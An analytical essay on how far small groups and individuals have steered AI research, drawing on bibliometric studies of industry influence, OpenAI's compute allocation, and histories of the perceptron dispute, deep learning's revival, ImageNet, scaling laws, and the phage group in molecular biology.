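The typical company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the typical publicly funded one. Other figures in the paper exaggerate the difference. It reports that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of publicly funded ones, but these percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group's h-index grows more slowly than its number of papers, so this calculation favours the smallest group. The paper also says that funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, but 0.133 is the correlation between the two. The share explained is the square of the correlation,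 about 1.8%.

The evidence that company-funded research is insular is weak. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than other papers cited them, but the equivalent gap was larger for publicly funded and unfunded papers. Company-funded papers cited more recent work than unfunded papers, but the difference was only about three months. The groups are also hard to separate, since papers by company employees who acknowledge no grant probably count as unfunded.

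Some company papers are cited because they present tools, such as Meta's PyTorch, which many researchers use to build neural networks. These citations are better evidence of steering than most, because the software makes some projects easier than others. But they don't show whether a particular person at Meta was essential.

*Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) also found that papers with a company author received more citations and more attention online. This advantage may be fairly new, because a study by Hartmann and Henkel, which they cite, found similar quality in company and academic papers from 2004 to 2016. A 2024 study listed in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that industry teams' papers were more likely to be highly cited and to propose models that set new records.

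Companies also seem to take up topics earlier. Färber and Tampakis describe an analysis by Hagendorff and Meding of 10,000 papers from three conferences between 2015 and 2019. Academic papers began to use fashionable terms such as "adversarial" and "reinforcement" about two years after company papers did. We would expect this delay if companies set the agenda, but also if both groups were heading for the same topics and companies had the equipment to start sooner.

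### Tracing ideas to employers

To see where ideas come from, Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, followed phrases through the citation network of 166,455 AI papers. Their main measure is the share of papers citing a given group's work on an idea that go on to use the idea themselves:

$$\sigma_{m,a} = \frac{d_{m \to m,a}}{d_{\to m,a}}$$

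Among papers that cite at least one paper from group a containing phrase m, the score is the fraction that also contain the phrase. Suppose 200 papers cite company papers that mention "transfer learning", and 60 of the 200 use the phrase in their own abstracts. The company score is 60/200, or 0.3. If 1,000 papers cite university papers that mention it and 200 of the 1,000 use it, the university score is only 0.2, even though more papers picked up the phrase from universities.

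Giziński and colleagues found no significant difference in scores across all phrases between universities and 17 large technology companies, which they call Big Tech. When they compared the same phrases in both groups, however, papers with Big Tech authors passed them on more often. Universities still supplied far more ideas, since almost 98% of the papers came from academic institutions alone. Giziński and colleagues conclude that talk of Big Tech's domination is too simple.

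A simpler explanation for Big Tech's advantage is that people who cite a company's paper on a method it invented are often using that method, whereas people who cite a university paper that mentions the method may have other reasons. The phrases are also a rough stand-in for ideas, since about a fifth of the 251 highest-scoring ones were unrelated or meaningless, such as "paper" and "results". The data end in 2020, before ChatGPT, and leave out most work by OpenAI and Anthropic because standard databases do not index it.

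Companies might also change how academics work when the two collaborate. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, compared about 9,250 AI projects that had released both a paper and code. Purely academic teams studied a wider range of topics than purely industrial teams, and 23.2% of their papers went on to formal publication, compared with 4.7% for industrial teams. For mixed teams the figure was 14.3%, and their choice of topics resembled that of industry.

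Houssard compared different teams, not the same academics before and after they joined a company project, so the results may reflect companies choosing academic partners who already share their interests. The publication rates also look low for a field that publishes mainly at conferences, which suggests that the database missed many published papers, although the gap between the groups may still be real. Unlike in the studies of company funding, purely academic papers in this sample received more citations than purely industrial ones, and papers by mixed teams received the most. Whether industry papers receive more or fewer citations, and by how much, therefore depends on which papers a study includes.

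### Researchers who moved to companies

Following researchers who change jobs can separate their influence from their employers', which comparing papers cannot do. Many prominent deep learning researchers took company posts in the 2010s, including Geoffrey Hinton at Google and Yann LeCun at Facebook, now Meta. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) traces the careers of about 60,700 AI researchers using papers from 2000 to 2020. About 8% started in universities or other public institutions and later moved to a company.

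Companies tended to recruit people whose work was already highly cited. Researchers who had published on deep learning were about 76% more likely to move to a company in a given year than those who hadn't. This fell to about 19% when Jurowetzki and colleagues controlled for citations, output and co-authors. Much of these researchers' appeal to companies therefore seems to have come from their publication records and co-authors.

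To estimate the effect of moving, Jurowetzki and colleagues matched each mover with a researcher who stayed in academia and had the same main field, similar numbers of papers and citations, and a career of the same length. After moving, movers ranked about 5 percentage points higher for citations than expected from their matches. In a model that let the effect change over time, it started at about 8 points and shrank by 0.7 points a year, which would put the movers level with the stayers after a little more than ten years. Few people had been at a company that long by 2020, so the end of this trend is largely extrapolation.

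The initial rise suggests that employers add to a researcher's standing, through computing power, data, colleagues or publicity. But a company might also recruit people just as their work is about to take off, which matching on past averages would miss. The later decline could mean that the researchers became less productive, or that they kept more of their best work inside the company, in which case their citations would fall even if their influence was growing.

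### How a frontier laboratory chooses its research

The leaders of a frontier laboratory steer its research largely by deciding how to allocate computing power. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that he and Jakub Pachocki, who runs research with him, rank about 300 projects every one to two months. They use the ranking to help decide how much computing power each project gets and to show about 500 researchers the company's priorities. Chen said that the hardest part is turning projects down. He also said that exploratory research uses more computing power than training the models themselves, so the ranking affects which new ideas OpenAI tests.

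By June 2026, Chen was describing a more directive system. In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), he said that each research group gives large blocks of computing power to three to five main bets. The groups cover pre-training (learning from huge amounts of data), reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for good answers), and work on making models behave as intended. Managers also receive flexible pools of computing power to use on ideas they believe in.

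Chen gave one example in which a few people seem to have steered the whole company. OpenAI decided to develop reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, when its existing methods were already working well and many employees saw no need for a new approach. Chen credited Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, with the conviction to pursue the idea, and said it took a lot of steering to get everyone behind it. OpenAI released the resulting model, o1, in 2024, and Chen says that no leading model can now do without reasoning.

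This is one executive's account of his own company, and leaders tend to get the credit for a success. Chen also said that many parts of OpenAI's research plan came from individual researchers whom nobody had told to work on them. He encourages people to challenge managers with evidence. Still, two people ranking the projects of 500 is a far more direct form of steering than any that a citation network shows.

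A programme can also depend on one person's position in the company. OODA Loop's *The two people shaping the future of OpenAI's research* notes that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Sutskever set up, disbanded soon after he quit. He may have been protecting the team. But Fortune reported that the team had been struggling to get computing power, so one disagreement within the company could have led to both his departure and the team's closure.

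### What publications leave out

Author lists do not show who made the research decisions. The transformer paper has eight authors. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, has 31 authors, and Google's 2023 report on its first Gemini models has more than a thousand.

Reports with long author lists distort co-authorship networks. A paper with n authors creates n(n − 1)/2 links between them, which is 465 for 31 authors and 499,500 for 1,000. On a 1,000-author report, someone who chose the model's design and someone who tested one component both gain 999 co-authors. Both would look far better connected than a university researcher who had written fifty papers with thirty close colleagues, but the number of co-authors is a poor measure of how much any of them influenced the field. Fractional counting has the opposite problem, since it gives each of the 1,000 authors only a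 thousandth of a paper.

A lot of important work never becomes a paper. Chen told Core Memory in late 2025 that OpenAI had unreleased models that performed as well as Gemini 3, which Google had just launched. Companies also increasingly publish outside the conferences that most studies cover. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* notes that the reports on Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT-4 appeared only on arXiv or a company website. Company-funded conference papers could therefore have fallen after 2020 partly because companies published elsewhere, rather than because they did less research.

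Bibliometrics, the study of science through its publications, can understate or overstate a researcher's influence. A decision to give one project computing power and refuse it to another produces no citation, so the people who decide may look less influential than they are. When a rival company copies an idea after using a product, no reference records where the idea came from. A researcher who moves to a secretive team may appear to stop contributing. Researchers named on a famous report may also get credit for choices they had no part in making. Studies of industry's influence are therefore most reliable for the years before 2020, when companies published more of their research openly, and least reliable for the laboratories that matter most today.

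### Talent or resources

Companies behave as if a few individuals matter a great deal. Chen said Meta tried to recruit half of his direct reports, and he guessed it had something like $10 billion a year to spend on talent. The career data also show that companies hired researchers who were already highly cited. On this view, talent attracts resources because laboratories give computing power to people who have shown they can use it well. Chen says OpenAI's research managers are often the people who previously did the best research.

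Alternatively, company resources may make these researchers look exceptional. The same researchers received more citations after they joined companies. Mixed teams with access to company resources did well in Houssard's sample, and Big Tech papers spread the same ideas more often than university papers did. A company may also pay a famous researcher for things other than ability, such as knowledge of a rival's methods or a name that helps with recruiting.

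Small differences in ability could become large differences in results if better researchers also get more computing power. Suppose one researcher is 20% better than another at choosing experiments, so a manager gives the better one ten times as much computing power. If results grow with the square root of computing power, the better researcher will produce about 3.8 times as much (1.2 × √10). Most of the difference that outsiders see would come from the extra computing power, though the manager might still have been right to favour the better researcher.

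Chen's remarks about recruitment fit this mixture. He said that OpenAI does not match Meta's offers dollar for dollar, and that it aims to keep a few key people while relying on its ability to develop new ones. He also told Latent Space that the best researchers are hard to recognise before they join, but that it usually becomes clear who they are within six months to a year. If so, a publication record is a poor guide to who will do well at a frontier laboratory. Differences between colleagues at the same laboratory can't come from the employer alone, although they can come from how the laboratory divides its computing power.

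How much a leader steers a field depends less on how they became prominent than on whether someone else in the same post would have made the same choices. OpenAI's work on reasoning may well reflect personal influence, because by Chen's account it was an unpopular bet when the company made it. Different leaders might well have started it later. But other laboratories might have started soon anyway, and we can't tell from OpenAI's internal history how long the work would have been delayed across the field.

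## Small groups in the history of deep learning and molecular biology

Neural networks were unpopular for much of their history. Most AI researchers gave up on them in the 1960s, many returned in the 1980s, interest faded again in the 1990s, and the whole field came back after 2012. A few people were prominent at each turn, so the history offers several chances to ask who changed whose work. Writers are also tempted to credit those people with changes that cheaper computers or new funding would have brought anyway.

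### The perceptron dispute

Neural networks go back to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts on networks of simple on-off units, and to the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a connection between two brain cells strengthens when one helps to fire the other. Hebb relied on evidence that the brain is full of loops, which the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó had found in the mid-1920s. *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (Liu, 2024) quotes a recollection that Lorente de Nó's mentor, Santiago Ramón y Cajal, urged him not to publish because the idea might ruin his career. He waited until 1934, the year Cajal died. If the recollection is accurate, one eminent scientist's advice delayed publication of an important finding by about ten years.

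In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and his funder, the US Office of Naval Research, announced the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. It challenged symbolic AI, in which programmers write rules for manipulating symbols such as words and logical statements. Marvin Minsky of MIT, a leader of symbolic AI, had been at school with Rosenblatt, and the two quarrelled publicly at conferences. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) reconstructed the dispute from documents and interviews with participants. He found that Rosenblatt argued persuasively enough to draw in other groups, including one at the Stanford Research Institute, but annoyed many others with his statements to the press.

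Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 perceptron researchers were asking for funds to build bigger machines that didn't seem promising. Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert set out to prove what the machines could not do, and published the results in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. Papert later admitted to some hostility, and to wanting to stop the field from wasting money and effort.

The perceptron they studied has a grid of input points, a middle layer of units that each look at some of the points, and an output unit. The output unit adds up the signals it receives, each multiplied by a weight, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold θ. Only these last weights change during learning. In the simplest case, the output unit looks directly at two points. Suppose it should fire when exactly one of them is on, a rule that logicians call exclusive-or. It must fire for each point alone and stay silent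 when both are off, so

$$w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad 0 \le \theta$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, and 2θ ≥ θ because θ is not negative. The unit therefore also fires when both points are on, which is wrong, and no choice of weights can prevent it.

Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity, meaning whether an odd or even number of points on a grid are on, only if at least one of its middle units is connected to every point. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had 400 points and 512 middle units, each connected to at most 40 points, so no amount of training could have enabled it to compute the parity of the full grid.

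They also showed that a perceptron whose units each see only a small area can't tell whether a figure is in one piece. Suppose, for simplicity, that the perceptron reports a single piece when its output unit's total is above zero. Take a broken figure so long that no unit sees both ends. Its total, S, must be zero or less. Redrawing the left end joins the pieces and adds a to the total, and redrawing the right end instead joins them and adds b. Both S + a and S + b must be above zero, so a and b must be positive. Redrawing both ends breaks the figure again, but because no unit sees both ends, the total is S + a + b. That is also above zero, so the perceptron wrongly reports a single piece.

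These proofs don't apply to networks with more layers of adjustable weights. Researchers knew by the early 1960s that adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves exclusive-or, but nobody had a good way to train such networks. Minsky and Papert offered only an intuitive judgement that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, attacked that judgement in a 1970 review, writing that multilayer machines were still mostly unexplored. He also pointed out that people can't tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, so a model of human perception doesn't need to compute parity.

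Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that all neural networks were a dead end. Olazaran attributes this to the strength of the opposing side. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already chosen symbolic AI, and the laboratories it funded at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford controlled most access to computers. In a later article, he argued that the accepted history of the debate grew out of symbolic AI researchers' need to justify their position. His approach assumes that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy, so he could hardly have concluded that it settled this one. By his own account, though, the perceptron researchers had tried for years to train multilayer networks and failed, which was a good reason to leave the field regardless of Minsky's views.

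The timing suggests that Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* changed less than its reputation implies. Bernard Widrow's neural network group at Stanford University and the group at the Stanford Research Institute had both moved to other work before the book was published in 1969. Growth in US science funding had slowed from about 1965, and an amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget limited its research to projects of direct military use. A Cornell colleague called Rosenblatt a victim of the amendment. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons when he died in a boating accident in 1971. But the book's arguments had circulated since the mid-1960s, so Minsky and Papert may have influenced people before they published.

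Minsky's and Papert's accounts of their influence changed with the popularity of neural networks. In 1981, Minsky said that the book had stopped a field that had produced several thousand papers, and that he and Papert had proved all the easy conjectures and left nothing for students. If so, they steered the field by using up the problems that beginners could solve. By 1988 neural networks were popular again, and Papert stressed that more than half the book was favourable to perceptrons. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the website The Daily Papert, he complained that the standard history cast him in a fairy tale that added to the excitement around neural networks.

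The retreat was also partial, and any effect Minsky and Papert had was mainly on American AI laboratories. Through the 1970s, researchers such as Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Stephen Grossberg in the United States kept working on neural networks, often as models of the brain. A 1973 report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council treated computer models of the nervous system as one of the field's three main areas.

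### The revival of the 1980s

In 1979 Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson organised a small meeting in La Jolla, California. Anderson told Olazaran that people were doing similar work without knowing about one another. Two years later, the psychologist David Rumelhart and others formed the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group at the University of California, San Diego. The group grew to 16 members, including Hinton, James McClelland, Terrence Sejnowski and Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Some members also met about once a year with a few outsiders. Jerome Feldman, who attended, called these meetings a "small kind of revolutionary cell". The Office of Naval Research and a private foundation funded the group's work. A Navy official later recalled that nobody was sure at the time that it would amount to anything.

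The group succeeded partly by recruiting researchers from symbolic AI. Rumelhart had taught courses on both *Perceptrons* and an earlier book by Minsky on symbolic methods, and had adopted the symbolic approach. He switched to neural networks after struggling to represent the loose, flexible knowledge people use to understand a situation. Hinton made the switch easier for others by presenting neural networks as a new way to build semantic networks, the webs of linked concepts that symbolic researchers already used.

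In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation, a way to train multilayer networks. It measures the error in a network's output, works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Several people had already found the method, as the next section describes. One of them, Paul Werbos, had met resistance in the 1970s when he proposed using it for neural networks, and he had no group behind him. The PDP researchers published two volumes full of working examples that same year, and thousands of people soon used the method. Rumelhart and his colleagues therefore steered the field, even though Werbos had found the method earlier.

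They also had better luck with timing. By the mid-1980s computers were far cheaper, parallel computing was fashionable, and symbolic systems were doing poorly at recognising speech and images. A group like theirs might have failed in 1974. The later history of *Perceptrons* supports this. In 1988 Minsky and Papert published an expanded edition that made much the same case as in 1969 and argued that the field's basic ideas had changed little, but this time hardly anyone left the field. Minsky and Papert's influence in the 1960s must have depended heavily on who controlled funding and computers, and on the lack of a training method.

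### Mapping the two camps

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, looked for this division in citation records. They collected 27,656 publications mentioning "artificial intelligence" from the Web of Science database and identified the 100 authors those publications cited most. They linked two authors when the same publications often cited both (co-citation), then used an algorithm that finds densely linked groups, which split the authors in two. Rumelhart, Hinton and Yann LeCun were at the centre of the connectionist, or neural network, group, and Minsky, John McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were at the centre of the symbolic group.

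People who wrote about AI tended to draw on one tradition or the other. But co-citation records which authors readers discuss together, whether or not those authors agree. The symbolic half of the map includes Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, philosophers known for attacking symbolic AI. The connectionist half includes Vladimir Vapnik and Leo Breiman, whose statistical methods competed with neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s. The map seems to separate symbolic AI from all kinds of learning from data, so it doesn't show the rivalry between neural networks and other statistical methods, which mattered most to Hinton and LeCun in their hardest years.

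Cardon and colleagues also charted the influence of the two camps from 1935 to 2005, using 106,278 publications with connectionist vocabulary and 65,522 with symbolic vocabulary. The symbolic camp led from the early 1960s, well before *Perceptrons* came out, which is further evidence that the book did not start connectionism's decline. The connectionist camp was clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s.

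The second date is harder to interpret. The search terms include "deep learning", which became common only after 2006. The line begins in 1935, decades before most of the vocabulary existed, so it presumably tracks older works that later publications cited. If so, the many deep learning papers published after 2012 would raise the apparent standing of neural network research from the 1990s. Some terms also match unrelated work. "Minimax" is common in statistics, and "lisp" is a speech defect as well as a programming language. Even a perfect chart would count engineers who used a small neural network to control a chemical plant alongside people trying to change the direction of AI.

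### The Canadian programme

By the late 1990s many machine learning researchers preferred Vapnik's support vector machines, which had clearer theory and were easier to train. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks. They already knew one another well, since LeCun had been a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton in Toronto and Bengio had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs.

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds long-term collaborations, backed a programme on neural computation led by Hinton, with LeCun and Bengio as members. The budget was small, by most accounts no more than about a million dollars a year, and much of the programme's value lay in regular meetings among people whose papers other researchers often rejected. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to prepare a deep network, one with many layers, by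 training one layer at a time. The next year, the organisers of NIPS, the main neural network conference, turned down a proposed workshop on deep learning. The group used CIFAR money to hold its own workshop nearby, and about 300 people came.

Hinton's students then carried the method into companies. George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed applied deep networks to speech recognition and worked with researchers at Microsoft, and Navdeep Jaitly took the work to Google. In 2012 Hinton published a joint paper on the results with co-authors from Microsoft, Google and IBM. This is unusually clear evidence of steering, because the names and dates show who brought the idea to each laboratory, and the laboratories then changed how they built their products.

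Hinton's 2006 paper started the revival of deep networks with a method that prepared them layer by layer, but this step turned out to be mostly unnecessary. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland trained deep networks without it, using ordinary backpropagation on graphics chips, and most researchers soon did the same. Hinton's paper therefore steered the field mainly by convincing people that deep networks were worth trying again, rather than by supplying the technique they ended up using.

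### ImageNet

In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 they ran an annual contest in which programs learned from 1.2 million images to sort new ones into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network in 2012. It had about 60 million weights, and they trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. It left the correct label out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within two years nearly all the leading entries were deep networks.

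*La revanche des neurones*, the French text of Cardon and colleagues' paper, opens with a computer vision researcher's account of the announcement. He says that Krizhevsky knew nothing about the field and had just wiped out ten years of careful refinement. He also recalls that when Li asked whether the networks differed fundamentally from the ones LeCun had built in the 1980s, LeCun said they were exactly the same. The story has clearly been exaggerated in retelling, since it makes Krizhevsky, a graduate student in his twenties, about 17. But it shows why the result converted people so fast. Experts in the room doubted that the method would work for other tasks, but they could not dispute the score.

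When *Perceptrons* came out, Block could reply that parity was not a fair test. The researchers whose methods lost to Krizhevsky's neural network in the 2012 ImageNet contest had already accepted the test and spent two years competing on it. Li therefore deserves a large share of the credit for the field's change of direction, although she was not a neural network researcher and had not built the contest to help those who were. Krizhevsky's network needed many labelled images to show its advantage, and few other public collections were large enough.

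### The transformer and the bet on scale

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. According to its author note, all eight contributed equally and are listed in random order. Jakob Uszkoreit, also according to the note, proposed replacing recurrence, in which a network reads a sentence one word at a time, with attention alone. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first versions, and Noam Shazeer devised several central parts. Attention came from Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, where he, Dzmitry Bahdanau and Kyunghyun Cho had added it to a recurrent translation system in 2014.

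"Attention Is All You Need" described a network without recurrence, which can process all the words of a sentence at once and so suits graphics chips. The largest version trained in three and a half days on eight chips and beat the best previous systems at translating English into German. The paper was mainly about translation, but most of its later influence came from people who used the design for something else.

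OpenAI, where Sutskever was now chief scientist, used it to predict the next word in ordinary text. Its first such model had 117 million weights in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had meanwhile measured how a model's prediction error, or loss L, fell as they increased its number of weights N. With plenty of training data, they found

$$L(N) \propto N^{-0.076}$$

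A model with ten times as many weights has a loss about 16% lower (10^−0.076 ≈ 0.84). The gain is small, but it was regular enough for a company to estimate how well a larger model would perform before paying to train it. Kaplan's group also calculated how to divide extra computing power between model size and training text. With ten times as much computing power, a laboratory following their formula would train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text.

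Other laboratories did much the same. In 2021 the Israeli company AI21, Google's sister company DeepMind, and Microsoft with Nvidia announced models with 178 billion, 280 billion and 530 billion weights, all trained on roughly the same amount of text as GPT-3. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this was the wrong way to divide computing power between model size and training text. They found that a laboratory with ten times the computing power should make both the model and its training text about 3.2 times larger. Their 70-billion-weight model, Chinchilla, beat the company's 280-billion-weight model with the same computing power. The episode is good evidence that a few people at OpenAI had steered their rivals, through either the formula or the example of GPT-3, because independent researchers would have been unlikely to make the same expensive mistake by chance.

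OpenAI's researchers were less clearly responsible for the general growth in model size. Nvidia had trained a model with 8 billion weights in 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020, a few months before GPT-3. Several companies were already building larger models, and OpenAI probably made them do so faster.

### Hardware and data

Some researchers think that these small groups mattered much less than the machines they used. In Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, Patrick Winston, an AI professor at MIT, says there were no impressive results "until computers grew up". A comment on the LessWrong forum post *the perceptron controversy* explains why the wait may have been unavoidable. An ordinary computer can run any program one step at a time by reusing a small piece of silicon, but a neural network has a huge number of connections that need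 to work in parallel. Special hardware for that would have been unaffordable when silicon was expensive.

A forecast Sejnowski made in 1987 fits this view. He estimated that simulating the brain would take 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 100,000 times more than the largest general-purpose computer could manage. Computing costs had been falling tenfold every five years, so he expected a machine that powerful to cost $3 million by about 2015. The match with deep learning's breakthrough is partly luck, because Krizhevsky's two graphics cards together reached only about a three-hundredth of that speed. Still, anyone who extended the trend in 1987 would have expected neural networks to struggle for another couple of decades, whoever was working on them.

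Sara Hooker, then at Google, made the best-known version of the argument in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. The title refers to cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Companies developed graphics chips for video games, but the chips happened to be good at the matrix multiplications that neural networks need. In 2012 a Google team used about 1,000 computers to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, a Stanford-led team trained a network of that size on three computers with graphics chips.

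Hooker also discusses capsule networks, which Hinton and two colleagues proposed in 2017 to fix weaknesses in the networks that had won at ImageNet. They run slowly on graphics chips, and the field never adopted them. Hinton was probably the most famous person in AI by then, which suggests that reputation alone cannot steer the field. Capsule networks may simply not have worked well enough, but that is hard to establish when so few people can afford to test them at scale.

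Hardware explains when deep learning succeeded better than it explains who made it succeed. Graphics chips became much easier to program for science in 2007, and every computer vision group could have bought them, but most did not try neural networks on them until 2012. The groups that tried earlier came largely from the laboratories of Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Schmidhuber and Andrew Ng at Stanford. Without these researchers, deep learning might have succeeded a few years later and under different leaders, but it is difficult to believe that computer vision researchers would have ignored a ten-point improvement in accuracy for long.

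Small groups may have more influence after their method wins the hardware lottery than before. Once neural networks had won, chip companies began designing processors for them, and later for transformers in particular. These chips make the winning method cheaper relative to its rivals, so the choices a few laboratories made around 2017 now affect which experiments other researchers can afford.

### Disputed credit

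The usual history of deep learning centers on Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. Schmidhuber has disputed this history for years. After the three published a review of deep learning in *Nature* in 2015, he wrote a detailed critique of its omissions. He pointed out that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in Ukraine had trained networks with many layers in the 1960s, and that the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa had published the core of backpropagation in 1970. Fukushima had designed a network in 1979 with much the same layout as LeCun's later ones. Schmidhuber also argues that he and his students deserve more credit, including for long short-term memory, a design he published with Sepp Hochreiter in 1997 that dominated language processing before the transformer.

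Many of Schmidhuber's objections concern dates, and he is largely right about them. Olazaran's thesis supports his general point, because it lists many people who continued working on neural networks in the 1970s, most of them European or Japanese. LeCun has replied that Schmidhuber keeps claiming credit he doesn't deserve. Hinton gave a more specific answer in 2020, saying that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that his contribution was to show clearly that it could learn useful internal representations, which was what made it popular.

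Schmidhuber was mostly talking about contribution and Hinton about steering, so both can be right. Ivakhnenko's networks came first but changed few people's plans in the West. Long short-term memory changed many people's plans, as Google, Apple and others built speech and translation products on it, so a history that leaves it out misjudges both who steered the field and who deserves credit. Counting only the famous three understates how many people set the field's direction.

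### The phage group

The physicist Max Delbrück became interested in bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria, in 1936. *Deep Reads*, an essay on the history of molecular genetics, traces his interest to a chance conversation while he was visiting the California Institute of Technology to work on fruit flies. Phages multiply in under an hour and cost almost nothing to grow, so he saw them as the simplest way to study how genes copy themselves. At the end of 1940 he met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee working on phages in New York. Luria later remarked that they were probably the only two people interested in phages from the point of view of molecular biology, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993).

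Max Delbrück, Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey became the core of an informal network called the phage group, which probably had a few dozen members by the early 1950s. From 1945, Delbrück and his successors taught a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York, where physicists, chemists and biologists learned the techniques in a few weeks. Members also met during the year at Caltech, where Delbrück became a professor. A Caltech article on the 1969 Nobel Prize he shared with Luria and Hershey describes him as the group's leader and credits him with a unifying influence on the new field.

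In 1944 Delbrück also persuaded colleagues in the group to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, that infect one strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and to grow them under standard conditions. Researchers could then compare results between laboratories, which had been difficult before, according to *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages*. *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution* describes how Richard Epstein and Robert Edgar later built a large collection of T4 mutants and gave it freely to other scientists.

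With this rule, Delbrück helped to steer his colleagues towards some discoveries but away from finding that some phages can lie dormant inside a bacterium and reappear generations later. None of the seven phages can do this, and Delbrück doubted that any phage could. André Lwoff, who worked in Paris outside the agreement, demonstrated it in 1950.

In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), the sociologist Nicholas Mullins studied how the phage group became a discipline. In his account, a handful of people with a shared problem turn into a communication network, then a cluster of teachers and students at a few places, and finally a specialty with its own jobs and funding. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, Mullins held that a group succeeds only if it has a research programme, and that most groups fail. *Internationalism and the History of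 Molecular Biology* places the phage group in an international network with other centres, including a Medical Research Council unit in Britain that studied the structure of biological molecules. James Watson trained as a phage researcher under Luria, but he and Crick worked out the structure of DNA at the British unit, using methods that the phage group did not practise.

ImageNet let strangers in computer vision compare their results, roughly as the seven phages had in genetics. In both deep learning and molecular biology, students took the work to other institutions, Watson to Cambridge and Hinton's students to Microsoft and Google. Both fields depended at first on patrons who did not ask for quick results. The Rockefeller Foundation supported Delbrück's move to the United States, and later the Navy supported the PDP group and CIFAR supported Hinton's programme.

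The phage group and the deep learning researchers also differed greatly. Delbrück's group chose its own standard phages and asked people to use them, while ImageNet came from outside the neural network groups. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio never agreed on one method, and the approach that won the 2012 ImageNet competition was closer to LeCun's than to the one Hinton had promoted in 2006. The phage researchers entered an almost empty area, whereas the neural network researchers had to win over people with established careers in rival methods. Industry had little use for phage genetics in the 1940s, but companies hired the leading deep learning researchers within a year or two of the 2012 result. Phage experiments also stayed cheap, so a student who left Cold Spring Harbor could start a laboratory almost anywhere, while a student who leaves a frontier AI laboratory today loses access to its computing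 power.

Comparing two famous successes can't show which of their shared features mattered, because groups that failed may have had the same ones. Rosenblatt's group did, with Navy money, a machine that other groups imitated and a leader with a talent for recruiting. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme started in the early 1980s with a ten-year budget of $850 million, had far more money than the PDP group or CIFAR's programme ever did. It prompted the American and British governments to launch computing programmes of their own, but its logic-based approach did not come to dominate AI.

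## Whether others would have made the same discoveries

When several people make the same discovery independently, the time between the first and second discoveries suggests how long the field would have waited without the first. Sociologists call such cases multiple discoveries, or multiples, and have collected them for about a century.

### The catalogues

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. According to AcaWiki's summary of Ogburn and Thomas's article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once the preconditions are in place and depends on no single inventor.

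Merton went further in 1961, after studying 264 multiples. He argued that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining, and that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished when he died in 1810. Other scientists later made the same discoveries independently. The historian John Hedley Brooke writes in the *London Review of Books* that Merton also took scientists' concern with being first as evidence that most single discoveries are "forestalled multiples", which a rival would have made if the winner had not published. But this concern shows only that scientists expect rivals to get there, and they could be wrong.

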